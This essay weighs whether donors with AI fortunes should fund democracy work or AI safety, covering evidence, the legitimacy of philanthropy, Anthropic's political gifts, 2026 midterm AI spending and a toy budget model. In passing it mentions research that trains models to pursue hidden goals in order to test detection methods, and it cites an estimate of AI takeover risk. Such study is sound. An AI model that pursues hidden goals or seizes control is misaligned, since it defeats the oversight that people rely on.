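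Votes are much easier to count than improvements in democracy, but the value of a vote varies greatly with how close the race is. Suppose a programme produces five votes for every $1,000. A $1 million donation would produce 5,000 votes, which could decide a close race for a state supreme court but would make no difference in one that the candidate wins by 100,000. Even when the votes decide the race, the donation helps democratic institutions only if the candidate protects them after winning. Focus for Democracy's *Our Criteria* refers to "pro-democracy candidates", but no randomized trial can check whether it identifies them correctly.

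### The same test for AI safety grants

The reader who criticized the midterm project also compared it with work on global catastrophes. In both fields, the reader wrote, most expected damage comes from unlikely but very severe events, some of the threats are new, and there are few randomized trials. Donors therefore have to weigh probabilities and mechanisms instead of relying on proven methods. This defends democracy work against demands for GiveWell's kind of proof, but it also means AI safety grants have no stronger claim to be evidence-based.

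One great advantage of AI safety is that researchers can run quick, repeatable experiments. They can train a model to pursue a hidden goal, try a method for detecting it, and learn within days whether the method works. If it fails, they can change it and try again the next week. Nobody can rerun an election with and without observers to measure the observers' effect.

The steps after that are harder to trace. The method has to work on more capable models than the one in the experiment. A company has to adopt it and act on the results, even when that delays a profitable product. Nobody can show that all this made a catastrophe less likely, so grantmakers look at whether other researchers use the work or whether companies hire the people who did it. Democracy donors similarly count lawsuits won or articles published.

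The final outcomes of democracy work are easier to assess, because democracies fail and recover often enough for researchers to compare more than 140 countries over decades, as Finkel and colleagues did. Their estimate of 0.3 points for $10 million is small and uncertain, but it is based on data about the outcome donors care about.

There is nothing comparable for AI. Even if $10 billion of AI work achieved the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley assume, $10 million of it would lower the chance of catastrophe by only one in a million, which is too small for any study to detect.

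AI governance grants are even harder to judge, and they closely resemble grants for democracy work. A donor who pays experts to draft an AI law can see whether it passes, but can't tell whether it would have passed without them or whether it will prevent a disaster ten years later. Donors who fund lawyers and lobbyists for electoral reform have the same problem.

Both kinds of grant can also do harm. The video about democratic collapse made some people more tolerant of violence, which the experiment showed immediately. No experiment could settle the argument over whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did more harm than good.

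Donors who require evidence about final outcomes will find a little for democracy aid abroad, less for democracy work in the United States, and none for AI safety. Donors who accept a good argument with evidence for some of its steps can fund all three. A donor who rejects a legal defence fund because nobody has measured its effect on democracy would be inconsistent to fund AI safety research, whose effect on extinction nobody has measured either.

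Donors with this much money could also pay for better evidence. When a fund has more good applicants than it can support, it could choose among the borderline applicants by lottery and compare what happens to the winners and losers. This would work for local newsrooms, county election offices and young AI safety researchers. For grants too large or unusual for a lottery, the grantmaker could publish in advance what should have changed after two years and let somebody else check.

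## Whether private donors should try to shape democratic institutions

Even if democracy grants work, critics of AI philanthropy have to explain why they want a small number of unelected people to spend billions of dollars on the country's elections, courts and newspapers. Even a small share of the new fortunes could double the field's funding, so AI donors would have a large say in which reforms get staff, lawyers and publicity.

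Rob Reich and Alexander Berger have argued about the power of private donors for about 15 years. Reich sat on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy split off from it, so he isn't a hostile outsider. When they debated in July 2026, they agreed about many particular gifts but not about whether a rich donor owes the public a justification. Asterisk, which hosted the debate, disclosed at the end of the transcript that it receives money from Berger's organisation.

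### Power or personal expression

Reich's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Big philanthropy uses private wealth to influence public life, so it is a form of power.
2. In a democracy, people who hold power should face scrutiny, however generous their motives.
3. Donors face very little. Voters can't remove them, and a foundation can last forever.
4. Taxpayers help to pay for the gifts through tax relief.
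5. The law should therefore push donors to use their power in ways that serve democracy.

In Reich's example, Bill Gates watches a documentary about a foreign social studies curriculum while exercising, likes it, and has his foundation try it out in American schools. Reich says he also has ideas about schools while exercising, but schools can ignore them.

Berger starts from the individual donor. He came to philanthropy after meeting the philosopher Peter Singer in college and asking what he owed other people. At GiveWell he advised people who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. He sees a billionaire's gift as the same sort of act on a larger scale, an attempt to bring about the donor's own idea of a good world. He finds Reich's view of the state "almost imperial" because it seems to demand a public justification for everything and leave too little room for personal freedom.

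The comparison with small donors works well for malaria nets, where a bigger gift mostly buys more nets. It works less well for schools or elections. A school board can ignore an offer of $500, but it will probably rearrange its plans for an offer of $50 million.

Reich accepts that people give to express their moral views, but asks why this should entitle them to tax subsidies, permanent foundations and limited accountability. Berger himself gave some evidence for this objection when he said that a donor in the top tax bracket can receive an effective subsidy of nearly two to one, while many small donors receive little or nothing.

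A simplified example shows how the subsidy gets so large. Suppose an early employee of an AI company owns shares worth $100 that cost almost nothing. Selling them would leave $76 after a 24% tax on the gain. If the employee can deduct their full value at 35%, giving them to charity saves $35 in income tax. The charity gets $100, the donor is $41 worse off than after a sale, and the government loses $59 in tax. State taxes can increase that loss.

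Berger considers this a fault in the tax code and doesn't think it undermines philanthropy in general. The subsidy can't be the whole problem, because gifts to election campaigns aren't tax-deductible and are a more direct use of power than most charity.

### Experiments that the public can adopt

Reich thinks philanthropy can still earn a place in a democracy. Companies need profits fairly soon and politicians need results before the next election, but a donor can wait 15 years to learn whether an idea works. He argues that donors should use this freedom to fund experiments, collect evidence, and then ask the public or its representatives to adopt what succeeded. Reich calls this an audition for legitimacy. Philanthropists would have to petition government, a humbler role than most of the company founders Reich knows would want.

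Some democracy work passes this test easily. Voters in four states rejected ranked-choice voting in 2024 after donors paid for campaigns to adopt it. The donors lost their money, but the process worked by Reich's standard because the public decided whether to adopt the reform they proposed.

Other work fits the test badly. People often bring lawsuits over voting rights because a majority has already decided against them, so requiring the majority's approval would defeat the purpose. The government also shouldn't take over an investigative newspaper. Reich suggests that donors save NPR, the American public radio network, or buy *The Washington Post*, so he evidently doesn't mean that every good gift must end with a government programme.

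The test also assumes that the decisions of democratic institutions show what the public approves of. If a legislature has drawn its own districts to keep the majority party in power, its refusal to change them isn't good evidence of what voters want. Reich acknowledges the vices of real democratic institutions and wants donors to help renovate them. But the worse the institutions get, the less a donor can learn from their decisions, and the easier it becomes for the donor to dismiss any decision as illegitimate. State referendums avoid some of this problem where they exist.

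### People who have no vote

Berger argues that even a perfectly functioning American democracy would neglect many people. The main beneficiaries of a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections and can't ask a representative to move research money from cancer to malaria. They are also too poor to attract much investment from drug companies. Farm animals can't vote either. Berger also cites housing, where Coefficient has historically been the largest funder of campaigns to build more. Most of the people who would benefit from new housing in a city don't live there yet, so they can't vote for its council.

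Reich conceded that his theory doesn't transfer easily to global giving, because there is no world government whose approval a donor could seek. He still thinks lasting solutions require a capable state in the country concerned. He considers humanitarian gifts worthwhile but second best to politics.

Berger's argument supports funding AI safety more strongly than funding democracy work. Future people can't vote and would lose everything in an extinction, so a longtermist can add them to Berger's list. Most of the people whom American democracy work would help can already vote. The exceptions include voters whom officials wrongly remove from the rolls, so a donor who protects voting access has a better answer to Reich than one who promotes a favourite policy.

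But donors who speak for those who can't speak for themselves are also hard to correct. City residents who dislike a housing campaign can vote against it, whereas future generations can't tell a donor in 2026 that they would have preferred different priorities.

### Changing policy and the state itself

Reich had praised Jennifer Pahlka's argument that the new donors should help reform government. Clara Collier, who edits Asterisk, told him that this looked like a very direct use of private power. Reich agreed that the danger of becoming "a plutocratic force" rises when a philanthropist tries to change policy or build state capacity.

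Reich still defended Pahlka's Recoding America Fund because it aims to repair public institutions rather than build private substitutes for them. Its reforms also need approval from legislators or the public. He would rather donors support core democratic values than partisan projects. American law allows donors to fund partisan projects, but Reich considers this political giving, not philanthropy.

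His warning applies to AI governance at least as much as to democracy work. A donor can pay the experts who draft an AI bill, the advocates who promote it and the journalists who report on it. Each grant may be reasonable, but together they could give one donor great influence over a subject that few legislators understand. Coefficient funds both Transformer and a large part of AI safety work, and no donor is in a comparable position in American democracy work.

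The usual three-part test therefore leaves out a problem with funding neglected causes. An extra dollar may achieve more in a field with few funders, but it also gives the donor more control over that field. Democracy work has many funders, which makes it less attractive to Berger but also somewhat harder for any one donor to dominate, at least until AI donors provide half of the money.

### Who decides which dangers count

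In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp accused their own field of being undemocratic. They argued that its most influential ideas came from what they called the techno-utopian approach. This combines longtermism with transhumanism (the hope that technology will greatly improve human beings) and total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing overall).

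If an existential catastrophe is the loss of humanity's potential, somebody has to decide what that potential is, and the answer affects which dangers seem worst and which remedies seem justified. Cremer and Kemp worried that a small, unrepresentative group was deciding this for everyone. They also warned that the fear of extinction could justify exceptional measures that are themselves harmful. They wanted a wider range of methods and more democratic judgment about which risks to take.

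Their trouble publishing the paper became part of their case. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Cremer said that some senior scholars privately feared that criticism of leading effective altruists would lose them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, and that some people tried to stop publication. She didn't know whether the fear was warranted. Researchers who depend on a few donors may censor themselves even if those donors would willingly fund criticism. Cremer wanted the movement to break up its large funding bodies, make their decisions transparent, protect whistleblowers and give people lower down more control over grants.

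Some reviewers answered that the field already had diverse views and welcomed criticism, and that no single approach dominated it. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry about their experience and publicly offered to fund more criticism of longtermism. His response was generous, though a funder would still be choosing the critics.

The charge also has less force against arguments that don't depend on longtermism, such as Shulman and Thornley's. Their case still relies on experts' estimates of the risks, but scientists don't need a vote before they study asteroids or viruses, and the same goes for AI. Public consent matters much more when donors want governments to act on the research, for instance by banning a technology.

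Concern about AI has also spread far beyond the donors. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy, cites an exit poll in which 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This makes it harder to describe worry about AI as limited to a few philosophers and billionaires. But it doesn't give donors a mandate to act on extinction risk, because a voter angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer.

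### Watchdogs that take AI money

Donors also have a conflict of interest when their wealth comes from the companies that democratic institutions are supposed to control. Anthropic's founders could support a newspaper that investigates AI companies, or a group that helps Congress regulate them. If a new law cut the value of Anthropic's shares by 10%, the founders' pledges to charity would shrink by about $11 billion at November's price. Any charity hoping for some of that money, even one that had nothing to do with AI, would have a reason to want the company to prosper.

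Anthropic's support for Public First Action raises this question most directly. The company gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work, and the group can't use them to influence any candidate's election. Public First's network also includes campaign groups that support candidates. Anthropic's money doesn't pay for their advertisements, but it may let the network raise more campaign money from other donors by covering other costs.

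Most of the nonprofit's money came from donors other than Anthropic. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and $20 million of that came from the company. Counting the July gift, Anthropic's share was at most about 40%. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders know of Anthropic's gifts because the company announced them.

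When it made the February gift, Anthropic argued that the policies it favours aren't for its own benefit, since they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also wants transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller firms. In July it called for governments to be able to slow or block dangerous releases. A company that cared only about avoiding regulation would be unlikely to ask for these measures.

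A law could make AI safer and also suit Anthropic, for example by requiring its competitors to run tests that it already runs. Groups that depend on Anthropic's money have a conflict of interest, which matters most for measures that Anthropic might oppose, such as a long halt to training or very strict liability. If a group never supports such a measure, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was persuaded by the arguments or worried about its budget.

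Smaller gifts can also create ties across civil society. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the members of its fellowship programme, Claude Corps, and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free credits to use Claude. The grants total only about $4 million, and the programme may do a lot of good. But some of these organisations may later have to take a position on AI regulation while their daily work depends on an AI company's product.

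Donors can reduce the problem by giving in ways that make it hard for them to punish a grantee. A watchdog that has already received ten years of funding can criticise its donor more freely than one that has to reapply every year. It also helps if most of the budget doesn't come from a single company or its staff.

### When defending democracy looks partisan

In the United States in 2026, much of the work on democratic institutions opposes actions by a Republican administration, although it is meant to protect the rules for everyone. Dustin Moskovitz, the source of most of Coefficient's money, is also a prominent Democratic donor. A Republican could reasonably suspect that "defending democracy" means defeating Republicans. AI safety groups need officials of both parties to listen to them, so a reputation for partisanship could reduce their influence on government AI policy.

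The Trump administration's attacks in September 2026 show how hostile a government can become. After several AI leaders called for slower development, Donald Trump called fears about AI a hoax. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for pushing regulation. Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was also running a pro-AI meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

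A week later, a Trump political adviser's memo against the movement was circulating in the White House. In it, the adviser accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*). Foreigners, shrimp and future people are close to Berger's list of those who have no vote. Berger considers helping them the best justification for philanthropy, while the adviser sees it as the best reason to distrust philanthropy.

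Anthropic had already lost some access by then. Months earlier, its staff had asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump, and White House officials advised against it. One official told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. People around the White House also thought the company employed too many liberals and former Biden officials.

The reports give little reason to think donors could have avoided the attacks by staying out of democracy work. They trace the attacks to warnings about AI, Amodei's politics, and the movement's interest in animals and future people. None of them mentions a grant to protect courts or elections. The attacks continued after Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October and ruled out using the fund's shares for political giving. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010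 blog post in which Amodei judged an adult's death to be worse than an infant's.

The fund's ban doesn't cover Anthropic's other money or personal political gifts from the company's founders and employees. According to Gage, Amodei and several of the company's researchers have given to Public First's campaign groups.

### What AI money bought in the midterms

Groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 congressional elections by Gage's count. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most of the money was spent before November. Even the higher total is only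 about 4% of what Kamala Harris's campaign and its allies raised in 2024.

| Network | Main known backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding the states | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic (nonprofit only); Amodei and Anthropic researchers (campaign groups) | Binding safety rules with support from both parties | Four Democrats won; one of five Republicans won |
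| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a political liability | All ten candidates they opposed lost; nine were Republicans |

The results, which come from Gage, mostly reflect party, although they look like a victory for the industry's opponents. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so groups that backed Democrats or attacked Republicans usually won. In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First supported the Republican, and the Democrat won.

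The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The two networks spent more on this primary than the Recoding America Fund plans to spend on government reform in a year, and the district would probably have had a representative who favoured safety rules whichever of the two candidates won.

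Most of the Republicans Public First supported lost in a bad year for their party, but its decision to support candidates from both parties may still be worth the money. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects strong AI legislation to pass in early 2027, partly because members of Congress will be less afraid of industry money. But even with 56 Senate seats, which he thought likely the morning after the election, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most laws require, and then Trump's signature.

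The wider campaign for AI safeguards looked more partisan than Public First did. Shortly before the election, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Pro-AI groups had split their money more evenly, with $18.5 million going to Republicans and $11 million to Democrats. A Republican senator deciding whether to trust AI safety advocates may not distinguish Public First from the groups that attacked fellow Republicans that autumn.

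Voters didn't seem to welcome AI money of any kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make such money toxic. A local election office or newspaper that accepts a large gift from an AI fortune could therefore lose some of the public trust the gift was meant to build.

### The price of staying silent

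The events of 2026 suggest that donors who avoid democracy work to keep their access to government may be making a poor trade. Anthropic kept its first gift to Public First away from candidates and still couldn't get Amodei a meeting with Trump. Access to one administration also loses value quickly. Democrats take over Congress in January, and some of them may remember which AI donors kept quiet while the administration pressured law firms and universities.

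Donors' silence can also weaken democratic institutions, which is why Levitsky and colleagues worry about donors who withdraw. AI safety groups have a direct interest in preventing this, because an administration that can punish a law firm for its clients could also punish a laboratory for publishing unwelcome test results about an AI model.

Still, not every organisation has to speak out. A technical group that helps officials test models might lose that working relationship by joining a lawsuit against them, and other groups can sue instead. Keeping the organisations separate, each with its own board, would limit the damage, although the memo about Anthropic's connections suggests that hostile officials will look for a common donor.

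Donors can also fund democracy work that either party might want when out of power. Republicans who will be in the minority in Congress from January have new reasons to value fair procedures there, and Democrats have similar reasons to want limits on the president. Independent election observers, protection for whistleblowers and well-staffed inspectors would serve both parties. Republicans are more likely to believe that a donor wants to protect the rules if the donor also pays to enforce them against Democrats.

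## Dividing a budget between the two causes

Large donors can fund both causes, so they have to decide how much to give each. A small model can show which disagreements affect that decision most. The model's probabilities and values were chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates.

### A model of two dangers

Suppose a world that keeps its democracy and avoids catastrophe has a value of 1, and a world that suffers a catastrophe has a value of 0. The model needs five more numbers:

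- *d* is the chance that democracy fails.
- *c0* is the chance of catastrophe if democracy holds.
- *c1* is the chance of catastrophe if democracy fails.
- *r* is the chance that people rebuild democracy after it fails.
- *v* is the value of a world that survives but never gets its democracy back.

A world where democracy fails but no catastrophe follows is worth *w* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*v* on average. The expected value, which weights every outcome by its chance, is then:

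*expected value = (1 − d)(1 − c0) + d(1 − c1)w*

The part before the plus sign covers worlds where democracy holds, and the part after it covers worlds where democracy fails. Measured in hundredths of the best world's value:

- Lowering *d* by one percentage point adds (1 − *c0*) − (1 − *c1*)*w*.
- Lowering both *c0* and *c1* by one point adds (1 − *d*) + *dw*.

In the baseline case, *w* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Reducing the probability of democratic failure by one percentage point adds 0.90 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.22, while reducing the probability of catastrophe by one point adds 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.94, about 4.3 times as much. The table compares this with two other cases. In all three, *d* is 30% and *c0* is 10%.

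| Illustrative case | *c1* | *r* | *v* | A point off democratic failure adds | A point off catastrophe adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 4.3 |
| Strong link: failed democracy makes catastrophe much likelier | 40% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| Permanent loss: democracy never returns | 15% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.9 |

Catastrophe prevention does well in the baseline because a world that loses its democracy is still worth 0.8 on average. Democracy work adds 0.22, of which 0.18 comes from avoiding the loss of democracy and only 0.04 from making catastrophe less likely.

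With the strong link, that 0.04 rises to 0.24, so more than half of the value of democracy work comes from preventing catastrophe. But this assumes that failing institutions quadruple the chance of catastrophe. Weak institutions could plausibly make AI more dangerous, but there is no good evidence that the effect is this large.

If the loss is permanent, democratic failure is almost as bad as catastrophe. Preventing catastrophe also becomes less valuable, since there's a 30% chance that the world it saves is worth only 0.1. The result still depends on *d*, the probability of democratic failure. If *d* were 5% instead of 30%, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth more than reducing *d* by the same amount.

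Donors who think in centuries might reasonably choose a higher *r* than V-Dem's recovery figures suggest, because those figures leave out democracies that return after decades. If *r* is 90% and the other baseline values stay the same, the ratio rises to nearly 12. A longtermist who doesn't expect lock-in should therefore strongly favour preventing catastrophe.

Uncertainty about lock-in has the opposite effect. A donor who thinks there's an 80% chance that the baseline is right and a 20% chance that the loss is permanent should average the gains in the two cases, weighted by those probabilities, which gives a ratio of about 2.6. So even a fairly small chance that AI will make dictatorship permanent affects the budget a good deal.

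### What a point costs

The ratios compare equal changes in probability, which rarely cost the same. In the baseline, money is better spent on preventing catastrophe unless lowering the probability of democratic failure by one percentage point costs less than 23% as much as lowering the probability of catastrophe by the same amount.

Both prices are mostly guesswork. If $10 billion of AI safety and governance work cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, as in the earlier calculations based on Shulman and Thornley's budget, one point would cost $100 billion at the same rate. Cutting the chance of democratic failure by one point would then be worth up to $23 billion in the baseline, $45 billion with the strong link, and $112 billion if the loss is permanent.

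American foundations spend around $3 billion a year on democracy, so $23 billion would pay for nearly eight more years at that level. In the baseline, democracy work would be the better buy if that spending lowered the chance of democratic failure from 30% to below 29%. That seems quite possible, although the studies of foreign aid suggest that money does little to stop a decline under way. If AI work were five times as effective as assumed, the same spending on democracy would have to cut the chance of failure by five percentage points.

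### Diminishing returns

The price of further progress on a cause rises as spending grows, because each extra dollar achieves less than the last. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause like AI risk would accomplish only about twice as much. On that guess, results grow roughly in proportion to spending raised to the power of 0.3. A donor does the most good by dividing the money so that the next dollar would achieve the same amount in either cause.

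Suppose neither cause has any funding yet, and the same budget would reduce either danger by the same number of points. In the baseline, the best split then gives 11% of the budget to democracy work. Giving everything to catastrophe prevention would achieve only about 8% less, so donors lose little by concentrating on the more important cause.

But the causes already receive some money. The next table assumes that other donors keep spending $3 billion a year on democracy and nothing on preventing catastrophe. The new budgets of $6 billion and $60 billion are roughly 1% and 10% of the AI fortunes, spent each year.

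| Illustrative case | Democracy's share if both causes start with no money | Its share of a new $6 billion a year | Its share of a new $60 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11% | 0% | 7% |
| Strong link | 24% | 0% | 20% |
| Permanent loss | 54% | 31% | 52% |

With a budget of $6 billion a year, Berger's argument that democracy is less neglected holds in the baseline and even with the strong link. It holds less well with $60 billion, when democracy's baseline share is about $4 billion a year, enough to more than double the field's funding. In the baseline, new money should start going to democracy only once catastrophe prevention has $24 billion a year.

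Karnofsky's rule was an intuition, and returns may diminish more slowly than it implies. In the foreign aid data, doubling earlier democracy funding cut the value of the next gift by about a quarter, compared with 38% under the rule. An essay from The Counterfactual quotes Julian Hazell, who made AI grants at Coefficient, as saying that his team tripled both its staff and its grants in a year and thought each dollar still did about as much good. The more slowly returns diminish, the stronger the case for concentrating the budget on whichever cause is better.

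Health charities show more clearly what more money does. GiveWell (2026) lowered its standard for funding a programme from eight times its benchmark to six, and expected this to add about $90 million in grants. Coefficient halved its own standard in July, when it committed $1 billion to GiveWell. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it will now pay about $100 to save a year of healthy life. The limit under the old standard would have been $50.

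### How fast a field can take in money

Catastrophe prevention probably couldn't use $24 billion a year any time soon. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. Spending would still have to rise more than twentyfold before the baseline favoured new money for democracy.

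People have misjudged the limits before. In 2016 Karnofsky expected strongly diminishing returns once a cause like AI risk received more than tens of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that grants for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In the same letter, dated March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Two months later his colleague Luke Muehlhauser expected that year's AI giving to be about $1 billion.

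Muehlhauser thinks the main limit now is the number of people who can choose grants well. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would usually otherwise sit in an account for another year. A commenter objected that five established organisations could each use another $10 million right away. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other donors, some uses fall below Coefficient's standard, and some requests are still waiting for staff to review them. The last reason fits his claim about a shortage of grantmakers, but the second is an example of diminishing returns.

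*The Absorption Problem* (Allardice, 2026) distinguishes a field's ability to take in money from its ability to do good with it. Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. When the pandemic began in 2020, GiveDirectly went from delivering $40 million a year to about $250 million. The money reached hundreds of thousands of families, but many staff burned out, and Allardice says the organisation took risks he wouldn't take again. Even the largest charities that run their own programmes spend only about $2–3 billion a year, and most took decades to get that big.

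The Counterfactual's essay argues that mass media and political campaigns could use billions of dollars immediately, because those industries already exist. Allardice, who used to run the petition site Change.org, is more doubtful because he has often seen large political spending provoke organised opposition and push neutral people into partisan camps. Democracy work has this problem too, especially where one party already sees it as an attack. A donor could spend $4 billion a year on it and mostly cause opponents to spend more.

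Limits on how much money a cause can use well can justify splitting a budget even when one cause matters much more. If a funder with $60 billion could spend only $5 billion well on catastrophe prevention, it should spend the other $55 billion elsewhere. Democracy work would be a good candidate for some of that money, but so would every other cause.

Donors can also increase the amount of money a cause can use. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a summer programme for AI safety researchers that some students were running as a side project. The programme, now called MATS, trains around 100 people at a time. Someone who wants to spend $100 million a year on AI's effects on democracy may first have to fund a few projects this small, since many of the organisations that could use the larger sum don't exist yet.

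### Dividing money among worldviews

Coefficient Giving divides its own budget using worldview diversification rather than a formula like the one above. This means putting substantial money behind several sets of beliefs about what matters and how to achieve it. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a view that includes animals.

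One reason to divide a budget between worldviews is that they may have no common scale for measuring good. For example, campaigns against cages could do far more good per dollar than malaria nets if chickens matter even a little, but they are worthless if chickens don't matter at all, and more data about chickens wouldn't settle whether they matter.

Another reason to divide a budget is diminishing returns. Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Suppose a certain sum does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others, and ten times as much money only doubles the result. A donor with ten times that sum gets 10 units by giving it all to the best worldview and 14 by spreading it evenly across all ten.

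Karnofsky also asked what people with different values would agree to if they didn't yet know which of them would become rich. They might agree that anyone who became rich should put some money into what the others care about most, up to the point where returns diminish sharply. By his rule, a rich donor who gave nine-tenths of the budget to the others' causes would still achieve half as much for their own favourite cause as if they had spent the whole budget on it, and everyone else would gain a lot.

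This is probably the best argument for AI donors to fund some democracy work even if they think it matters less. It would also apply to donors who reject the critics' numbers. However, Karnofsky thought such an agreement might also direct more money to areas where the rich donor could make the greatest difference, such as neglected ones. Several large foundations already support democracy work.

None of Coefficient's four worldviews treats self-government as valuable in itself, so a grant to protect courts or elections has to qualify as a way to prevent catastrophe or improve people's lives. A donor who thinks democracy matters apart from its results would need to add a fifth.

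The usual objection to separate budgets is that they can make a donor inconsistent. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that Open Philanthropy's relative values were inconsistent in this way. Suppose one budget pays $5,000 to save a life while another turns down projects that would save one for $3,000. Moving money from the first budget to the second would save more lives, so the donor is inconsistent unless they think the two kinds of life-saving can't be compared.

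The objection is fairly strong when the choice is between democracy and catastrophic risk. People disagree about the two causes partly because of values, which *v* represents, but also because of facts, such as how often democracies recover. A donor can include these factual disagreements in one calculation more easily than disagreements about the moral status of chickens.

### Why donors might specialize

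Even if the best overall split is 80% to 20%, not every donor has to follow it. Karnofsky didn't recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is much better. Such a small donor hardly affects the returns in either cause, so the whole gift should go wherever the next dollar does the most good, given what everyone else is spending.

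Donors also differ in what they can usefully fund. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that METR, which tests AI systems, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without losing its independence. An individual with no ties to an AI company can pay for that work. Most money for AI safety is tax-deductible and comes with limits on lobbying, so someone willing to give up the deduction can fund projects that other donors can't.

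Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* estimates that Coefficient can typically point outside donors to gifts two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant from its main funder, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient was trying to attract those donors, so it had a reason to be optimistic. But if lowering either danger by one percentage point would otherwise cost the same, even a twofold advantage would put catastrophe prevention ahead by about 1.8 to one in the permanent-loss case.

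Most of the newly rich will probably rely on another organisation's staff to direct their giving. In the debate Asterisk hosted, Rob Reich said that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, give their money away while they are alive, and avoid employing many people. They can usually manage only two of the three. Reich suggested giving through organisations like Coefficient. That would solve the staffing problem, but it could let a few professionals who think alike decide how to divide the money between the causes.

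Specialization can fail if every donor assumes that somebody else is funding one of the causes. It would help if donors published their grants promptly and had some advisers who know both fields, since a specialist in either one has little reason to tell a donor to fund the other.

### Giving now or holding reserves

A reserve lets donors respond to a crisis or act on better information. It can also grow in the meantime. But the money may be much less useful by the time they spend it.

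If there is a 10% chance that an AI takeover makes the money useless within the next year, as Christiano estimates, the reserve would have to grow by more than 11% in that year just to keep the same expected value. At the expert panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030, almost any investment return would make up for the risk. People who agree about the value of both causes can therefore still disagree about when to give.

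Formal models give different answers about how much donors should spend on AI risk each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concluded that they should spend at least 5% of their capital annually, and in some cases up to 35%. Donors were spending at most 3% at the time. In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeded 5%, even if powerful AI was coming soon, though its author didn't think the model was correct.

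In August 2026, effective altruists argued over William MacAskill's suggestion of saving money for an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the savings would do far less good by then, because people would either have already lost or be winning with plenty of money, and the best chances to change the outcome would be gone. This argument seems too strict for democracy work, since courts and elections might need defending during such a period, when other donors could be too busy with AI to help.

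Coefficient Giving is spending faster now because it expects much more money to arrive later. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) argues for smoothing total spending over time, so donors with cash today should give before those whose wealth is still in shares. Groups also need time to hire and plan before they can use larger gifts. Both points apply to democracy groups, which often get their money too late in an election cycle. The danger is that groups expand and the expected money never comes.

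Short AI timelines don't make it safe to postpone slower work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that some strategies useful on long timelines, such as building an AI safety field in China, lose value if people start them late. The same is true of training judges and reporters.

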